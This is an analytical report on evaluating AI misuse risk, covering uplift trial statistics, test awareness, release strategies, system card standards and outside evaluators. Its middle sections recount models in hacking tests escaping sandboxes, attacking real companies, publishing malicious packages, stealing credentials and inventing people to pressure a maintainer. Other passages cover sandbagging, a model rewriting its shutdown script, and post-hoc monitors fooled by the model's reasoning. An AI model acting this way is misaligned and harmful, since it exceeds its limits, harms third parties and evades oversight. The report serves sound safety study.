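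Several other results favoured the group with models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They added this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still a good reason not to treat the main result as proof that the models were useless.

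According to the records, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and 40% of the people who had them never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. This may explain why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These findings support those who stress tacit knowledge, at least for beginners in 2025. Brent and McKelvey could be wrong about how far most people would get with the models' instructions, even if they are right that the instructions were accurate.

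It is harder to judge how well this result applies to a real attacker. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory trials can mislead in both directions. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, but they had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks between sessions and were presumably less determined than a terrorist. The models are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues themselves advise against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

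### What a negative result rules out

A trial can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it included too few people. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the three central tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and with so few successes, a trial of that size could detect only a very large effect.

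With about 75 people per group, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 20% is roughly the smallest that a trial would reliably detect, meaning it would find a statistically significant difference about 80% of the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% as reliably would take about 435 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculate that their own trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So even if a model doubled the number of beginners who succeed, a trial of this size would probably find no significant difference.

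For this reason, the range of effects that fit the data matters more than the trial's conclusion. In the main comparison, the success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without them. A developer who would delay a release if the model doubled an amateur's chances could not use this trial to justify going ahead.

Some thresholds may be impossible to reach, whatever the sample. In a written trial on acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic counted a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. People with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, no model could have reached the threshold.

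Suppose a model attempts a task alone 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 14%, it would still fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, 20 failures are therefore compatible with any true rate up to 14%. That is a serious gap in the evidence, since attackers can try again and need to succeed only once.

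| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest true success rate they are compatible with | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

Running more attempts only reduces the effect of bad luck. If the tester's instructions are poor or the token budget is too small, the model may fail 300 times for the same reason, and an attacker who avoids the mistake will get better results than those in the table.

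### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, examined whether models can distinguish the two by showing 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

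Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. The scores also do not show that models act on what they notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise.

But a model's answers are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. In AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. For its predecessor the figures were 72% and 11%. A developer that only searched the model's answers for remarks about being tested would conclude that the problem was shrinking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language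 Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

A model that recognises a misuse study as a test could deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging, or refuse a request it would normally answer. Either would make it look safer than it is. It could also behave worse than usual because it treats the consequences as unreal. It is still unclear how often any of this distorts misuse studies. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how easily models recognise each test and publishing that figure next to the result. Readers could then at least see which results to trust least.

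### The break-ins of 2026

To measure what a malicious user could do with a model, researchers have to turn off some of its safeguards, which leaves it most able to do damage. In 2026, models in this state attacked real organisations during hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on 21 July. Several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were working on a hacking test in an environment whose only access to the internet was through an internal server for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the test's solutions from its database. The stolen answers could not show whether the models were able to do the set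 tasks, but the theft was strong evidence that they could hack.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. All three happened in environments built by Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. A third, experimental model scanned about 9,000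 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first blamed the attacks mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models had written in their reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation. In September it disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with changes that made it clearer the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards finishing the task, and says it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. Its pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious.

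AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests because real attackers have it. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the worst case, the model tried to secretly insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

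### What safe testing now requires

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The main practices correspond closely to what went wrong.

| Precaution | The failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Cut the test environment off from the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open |
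| Have the model look for ways out first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment | OpenAI's models found a flaw that nobody knew about |
| Confirm that the task has a solution | Errors in some of AISI's prompts made the intended solution look impossible |
| State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as facts | Anthropic's prompts stated, wrongly, that there was no internet access |
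| Monitor the run live, and end it if the model goes beyond its limits | AISI had only a general security alarm, which went off three days after the first unauthorised actions |

The monitor has to follow the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

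These precautions make tests less realistic. A model without internet access cannot look up a tool or a known flaw, as an attacker's model could, so it may score lower than it would with access. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access and is building controls that permit only the connections a task needs. This is a sensible compromise, but OpenAI's models escaped through a similarly narrow opening. Since October, AISI has held that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, a position it published with its analysis of the incident (AISI 2026). A developer that cannot meet this standard with the connection open should close it and report the score as a lower limit on what an attacker could do.

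## Choosing how to release a model, and how much time a staged release buys

Once a developer has some idea of what a malicious user could do with a model, it has to decide who gets access and in what form. Because test results are always uncertain, this decision depends largely on whether the developer could notice and correct a mistake after release.

### What a developer can see, correct and take back

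| Form of release | What the developer can observe | What it can correct | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: only its own staff use the model | Whatever its own systems record | Everything | Nothing is out, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted partners | Who each user is, and any use that the contract lets it log | Safeguards and the list of partners | Access, but not what partners have already learned |
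| Hosted access for the public | Requests and answers, though users can hide who they are | Filters, accounts and the model itself | Access, but not the answers users have saved |
| Open weights | Public reports, research and complaints | Only later versions | Nothing |

A developer can move down this table at any time but cannot move back up from the last row, which is a good reason to start near the top when tests were inconclusive. No government could force the withdrawal of model files already on thousands of private computers. Hosted access is much easier to reverse. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

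The options in the upper rows have drawbacks too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models, argues that this speeds up research and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It adds that defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines. A hospital could then check its software for flaws without sending the code to another company. A model kept in-house can also still do harm, as the break-ins during hacking tests showed.

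### Filters do not travel with the weights

The developer of a hosted model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and also runs filters that block requests or answers. People who download the weights get the refusal training but not the filters, which stay on the developer's servers (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without filters gives useful help with 60 out of 100 dangerous requests, and that filters block 57 of those 60 answers. A study of the hosted service would find that malicious users get help 3% of the time. The same model, downloaded without the filters, would help them 60% of the time, twenty times as often.

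A recent evaluation of a DeepSeek model found a gap of this kind. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to the testing organisation Concordia AI. A developer that tested the model only with guardrails would have missed more than two-thirds of the attempts. The test concerned loss of control, not misuse, so the ratio may differ for hacking or biology.

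Users of an open-weight model can fine-tune away its refusal training. A study of an open-weight release should therefore test a version without that training, and ideally one also fine-tuned for the dangerous task. Results from a model without refusal training overstate the risk of the hosted service, so a developer that plans to offer both needs separate results and a separate decision for each.

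### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in important software. The partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected the company's reasons and test results that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

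The main reason was the model's skill at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in 29 more cases it gained partial control of the processor. Firefox's makers had already fixed these flaws, so Anthropic could measure the ability without endangering anyone who had updated the browser.

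This was better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2. It concerned a specific step in an attack and compared the model with its predecessor, and the difference between 2 and 181 is far too large to be chance. It did not show how often criminals would succeed against organisations with several layers of defence. But Mythos Preview also wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws together and escaped two layers of protection, and another exploit that gave a stranger full control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system. These are the steps that matter for a group like the ransomware gang discussed earlier, which could program but could not find or exploit new flaws.

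Outsiders could check part of this. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison searched OpenBSD's public records and found a matching fix, dated 25 March, to code about that old. So at least one serious flaw had been fixed before the public knew the model existed. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

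After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm the report, write a repair and get users to install it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports, many of them very good. Anthropic offered partners $100 million in credits for using its models and donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. The credits can also pay for drafting repairs, but they don't give volunteers more time to review those repairs.

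The delay also withheld less from attackers than it might seem. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written reports had been mostly worthless until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good across open-source projects. Most of the good reports presumably came from models that were already available. If so, attackers could already use AI to find flaws, and Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to exploit them reliably. That ability is still worth withholding, since Opus 4.6 almost always failed to exploit flaws.

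Those left out included independent researchers, maintainers of small projects outside the programme, and every company that was not a partner. They could not search their own software with the model, although they would face the same attackers once similar models spread. Willison, who also lacked access, wished that OpenAI had joined. He observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to generate excitement, something OpenAI had earlier been accused of doing. He still thought the caution was justified, largely because security specialists with no stake in Anthropic were giving the same warning.

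A harder objection is that Anthropic chose who got to defend themselves first. Choosing large technology companies makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly, since billions of people use their software. But these companies are also among the organisations best able to protect themselves. A developer could partly meet the objection by publishing how it selects partners and reserving places for maintainers of important software who have little money.

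Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It aimed to let people use models of that class once it had safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. This is more useful than waiting a fixed number of months, because the developer learns whether its filters work while a failure would do less harm. But outsiders cannot check whether a developer has made enough "progress" on safeguards.

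### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek cannot rely on filters in the same way, because most of its influence comes from models that people download. On 3 December 2026 it published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

DeepSeek will approve hosting a model and publishing its weights separately. In each of the four areas, the company compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models offered only as a service, rather than relying on overall rankings (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). Comparing by area is sensible because a model that is mediocre on average could still be the best in the world at hacking.

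| Tier | Ability in the area concerned | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the risk is to the company's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee. DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
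| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The analysis must show a margin of safety below the red lines, which DeepSeek records internally. The committee must approve |

Every model that DeepSeek plans to release with open weights must go through the tests without guardrails. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the other procedures. Testers assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that form of release reduce the risk enough. For each harm, the company records the severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, the risk the release adds, and its contribution to the cumulative risk. Where possible, it prefers protections that still work after release. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch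 to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

DeepSeek's procedure is a considerable advance on publishing weights by default, and several parts of it correct faults in earlier studies. It requires testers to examine roughly what people will download, and a bad result can stop a release. According to ChinaTechNews, testers remove only the external guardrails on the server. DeepSeek would learn more about the worst case if it also removed the model's refusal training.

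The weakest part is the use of other models as a baseline. Suppose a DeepSeek model equals the best closed models at hacking and therefore falls into L3, so DeepSeek withholds the weights. Four months later the closed models have improved, and the same model falls into L2. Then another company publishes the weights of a better model, and DeepSeek's drops to L1, where it needs neither the red-line analysis nor the committee's approval, even though the model itself hasn't changed. As with any comparison between rivals, the least cautious developer sets the level, and small increases in risk can add up. Recording cumulative risk would help only if someone added up the figures and could act on the total.

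The highest tier depends on a margin of safety that DeepSeek judges for itself. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin. Judgement is hard to avoid, since a number that looks precise can come from a saturated question set or a small token budget. But two careful experts could disagree about whether a margin is sufficient, and an outsider would have little evidence to decide who was right.

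The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate a model separate from those that manage its release, which reduces the pressure on testers. But the people who make the final decision all work for the company, and some build or sell the model. 刘 doubts that companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek's policy is too new for anyone to know whether it will.

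### Calculating the time bought

A staged release buys time only until someone else releases an equally capable model that malicious users can get. If a developer would otherwise publish its weights today, waiting buys either the length of its delay or the time others take to catch up, whichever is shorter. OpenAI waited nine months to release the full GPT-2 but bought only about six, because the Brown students published their copy in August.

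For a model that stays hosted behind good filters, the important date is usually when an equally capable open-weight model appears. There are two recent estimates of how long that takes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months on 16 October.

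One reason the estimates differ is that they measure different abilities. Raschka used benchmark scores of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis, while Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity. A developer can be close to the leaders on average and much further behind in one area, which is also why DeepSeek assigns its tiers area by area. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is the better guide for a decision about hacking risk. Neither figure should be applied to biology without checking how open-weight models do there.

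The lag also depends on when it is measured. It shrinks suddenly when a developer publishes a strong open-weight model, then grows until the next one. If a new open-weight model is three months behind and no better open-weight model appears for four months, the lag reaches seven months, provided the closed models keep improving. Two careful measurements seven weeks apart could therefore disagree even if they used the same test.

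The lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving as well as on the gap in scores. If the best open-weight model is six points behind on some test and the leaders gain one point a month, the lag is six months. If they gain two points a month, it is three months. A shorter lag can therefore mean that open-weight models are catching up or only that all models are improving faster, and defenders get less time in both cases.

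A lag of six to seven months from 7 April would put an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. The general lag of three months would put it in early July. The later dates are more plausible because the danger lay in the model's hacking ability. They may be too early if the lag is measured from publicly available closed models, since Mythos Preview was ahead of those. Models from rival companies could have shortened the head start. In April, Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws and that the company had better models coming. But a hosted rival model ends the head start only for attackers who can get past its filters.

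Whether six months is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose partners find 3,000 serious flaws and maintainers can repair 100 a week, so the repairs take 30 weeks. If an equally capable model becomes downloadable after 26 weeks, attackers can use it to look for the 400 flaws still unrepaired. If maintainers worked twice as fast, they would finish in 15 weeks, leaving users 11 weeks to install the updates. A developer that wants more from a delay may therefore do better to pay for reviewers than to hold the model back for another month.

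### What one developer can do alone

The time a staged release buys depends more on the number of capable rivals than on how cautious any one of them is. Suppose each rival will release an equally capable model within the next 12 months, independently of the others and with equal probability at any moment. With one rival, the average wait until the first release is six months. With *n* rivals it is 12/(*n* + 1) months, so with five it is two months. If one of the five holds back for the whole year, the average wait rises to 2.4 months, a gain of about 12 days. If four hold back, it rises to six months.

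Real developers are not independent, since they copy each other's methods and react to each other's announcements. The calculation still shows why caution can seem pointless to each company acting alone, yet be valuable if most companies adopt it. If the leading developers of open-weight models adopted rules similar to DeepSeek's, the wait for a downloadable model could grow by months, but a single strong developer without such rules would undo much of the gain.

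A cautious release by one developer can give defenders time to prepare and keep early use of a new ability where someone can observe and stop it. Both help a good deal when there are specific flaws to repair, as there were with Mythos Preview. A delay does much less against harms such as disinformation or fraud, which software updates can't fix and which people mostly learn to cope with by encountering them. It also can't keep an ability from becoming available once several organisations are close to having it. A developer that finds a serious danger should therefore use the time to warn defenders and the rivals who are about to build the same thing, with enough evidence to convince them.

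## Publishing the study and having outsiders check it

A warning about a model, or an assurance that it is safe, persuades people only if they can judge the evidence behind it. Developers usually publish this evidence in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its safety tests. Readers did not see the testers choose the questions, give up on an attempt or argue about a result, so the report has to include enough detail to make up for that. Where it can't, someone independent has to check the evidence for them.

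### What a report has to contain

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. So far it covers only question sets, not expert probing or trials with people.

| Part of the report | What a reader should find there | What the reader can't tell without it |
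|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The harm in question, the result that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | Whether a score of 60% is alarming |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how often markers agreed | Whether the score rests on 30 questions or 3,000 |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and how testers drew out its best performance | Whether a low score reflects the model or the testers |
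| Performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs and the range of uncertainty | Whether a difference between two models is just chance |
| Baseline | How human experts did on the same test, or another comparison and the reason for it | How the model compares with people who could do the work |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any disagreement among them | How close the decision was |

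*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied these criteria to three system cards that were among the most detailed of their time. OpenAI's report on o3 met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. On their best-scoring tests, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 criteria and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

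All three companies published before STREAM existed, so none could have followed it. The graders had also helped write the standard, and the totals depend on their view of what matters. But anyone can check the omissions, and some affect how a result should be interpreted. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests that o3 was no more dangerous. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later had both models pick every correct answer, a harder task, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

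Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found the model ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for planning. The set is also too small to give a precise score. A model that answers 23 of the 33 questions correctly scores 70%, but it could plausibly score anywhere from 53% to 83% on a much larger set of similar questions.

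All three reports missed the same seven STREAM criteria. None gave a sample question, fully described elicitation, or stated what specific finding would have overturned its conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because without that statement an outsider can't tell whether the study could have changed the release decision. Even a study with a high STREAM score can be poor, though, because a developer could perfectly document a badly chosen test.

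Many open-weight models come with only a model card, usually a shorter document on the download page. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, testing and alignment from 68 such cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. Only 38.1% of the claims had good support, and 20.1% had none. Safety claims were less well supported, with 26.3% having good support and 28.1% having none.

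### From scores to a conclusion

A developer can report its scores fully and still draw a conclusion that does not follow from them. Critics argued in 2025 that companies' published results mostly did not support their claims of safety, because the companies seldom explained how they had reached those claims from the results.

The biology tests of o3 show the problem. OpenAI judged that the model had not reached its "high" threshold, at which a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats, but said its models were on the cusp. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored near the top of the scale on the first and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three.

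These scores look more like evidence that o3 was dangerous than evidence that it was not. To conclude that it was not, OpenAI needed another premise, such as that a novice with expert written advice still fails in the laboratory. OpenAI could have stated that premise in its report, given evidence for it, and said what result would change its mind, but it did not. Its conclusion may still have been right, since the laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit for beginners. But the trial started after o3's release, so readers in April 2025 had only the scores and OpenAI's conclusion.

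A developer can reasonably have its experts weigh all the evidence together instead of relying on a single score, but it can still list in its report what they weighed and which parts mattered most. This would take a few pages and no new experiments. Critics also complain that companies put too little effort into elicitation, a problem that is more expensive to fix and harder for readers to see. When other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

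Some later reports explain much more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, followed by a section on limitations. A reader who rejects one claim can see which conclusions depend on it. The chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which matters more for misuse, is less formal. Anthropic also disclosed an embarrassing lapse that outsiders could hardly have discovered, which The Next Web reported under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

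Even so, Cotra (2026) complained the following month in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies still do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra was writing about loss of control, where methods are less settled than in biology. One of Anthropic's sub-claims, for example, is that a certain kind of fault is "somewhat unlikely", and it is hard to imagine an observation that would prove this wrong.

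### Who does the testing

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and other organisations ran about 166, or roughly two per system card. Different developers use the same outside evaluators, some of which receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small group of philanthropies, companies and governments provides much of the funding.

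These counts treat a two-day check and a two-month review alike, so they can't show how much of the important evidence is independent. In-house testing also has advantages, since a developer's staff know the model best, can switch off its safeguards and can start long before an outsider gets access. But their colleagues are waiting to release the model, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat at least the tests on which the release decision depends.

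Readers often can't find out how independent an evaluator was. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that every evaluation report should state who the evaluators were, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and who paid them. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Seventeen contained nothing about selection or payment, and thirteen contained nothing about access or resources.

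Payment became a public issue in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would host evaluators from the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Faculty, the London firm leading the work, belongs to Accenture and had earlier worked with Anthropic on one of the biology tests for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture could survive losing the contract, but its evaluation team might not, so the team's favourable findings deserve less weight than its unfavourable ones.

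### Access, time and money

An outside evaluator can only find what its access allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Very little | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
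| 2. Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | A substantial amount | A model much more capable than the last |
| 3. White-box | Also examine all the model's internals and fine-tune it | Nearly everything relevant | A release decision that depends on the evaluation |

Even at the first level, a developer can supply a version of the model without refusal training or filters. This may matter more for a misuse study than anything else in the table, because an evaluator who tests only the finished product can mistake a refusal for inability. Open weights give everyone white-box access, but evaluators need that access before release if they are to influence the release decision.

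Outside evaluators often have less time than they need. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas some assessments last more than 20 working days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of the weeks they once had, and that several often shared one connection with a cap on its use. If an evaluator wants to make ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and the cap allows 60 attempts a day, the full study would take about 17 days. Five days would allow only three attempts per task, and a model that fails all three could still have a true success rate of 63% on that task.

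METR ran into such limits when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR had too few hard tasks left to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It therefore relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

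Harder tests cost money. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking benchmark would need unpublished software flaws that cost $50,000 to $100,000 each and that hostile governments also bid for. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks these constraints exist mostly because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that turns down a test because it has too little time may not get access to the next model.

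### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 are a good test of what outside checking can achieve. The reviews covered misalignment and the automation of AI research, not misuse, but a reviewer of a misuse study would face the same problems of access and secrecy.

In one review, published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had used a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on this evidence alone. It agreed because of information that had emerged since the model's release, including results from METR's own evaluations.

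On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

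When outside reviewers agree that a model is safe, their reason matters as much as their agreement. If good safeguards keep the model safe, a more capable successor with the same safeguards may be safe too. But if the model is safe only because it is not very capable, their conclusion may not hold for the next release.

METR had access to far more information for its November assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's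 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states these conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what readers of the public August report missed. Anthropic told them that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement made the answer sound more settled than Anthropic believed it was, though it was not false.

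In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

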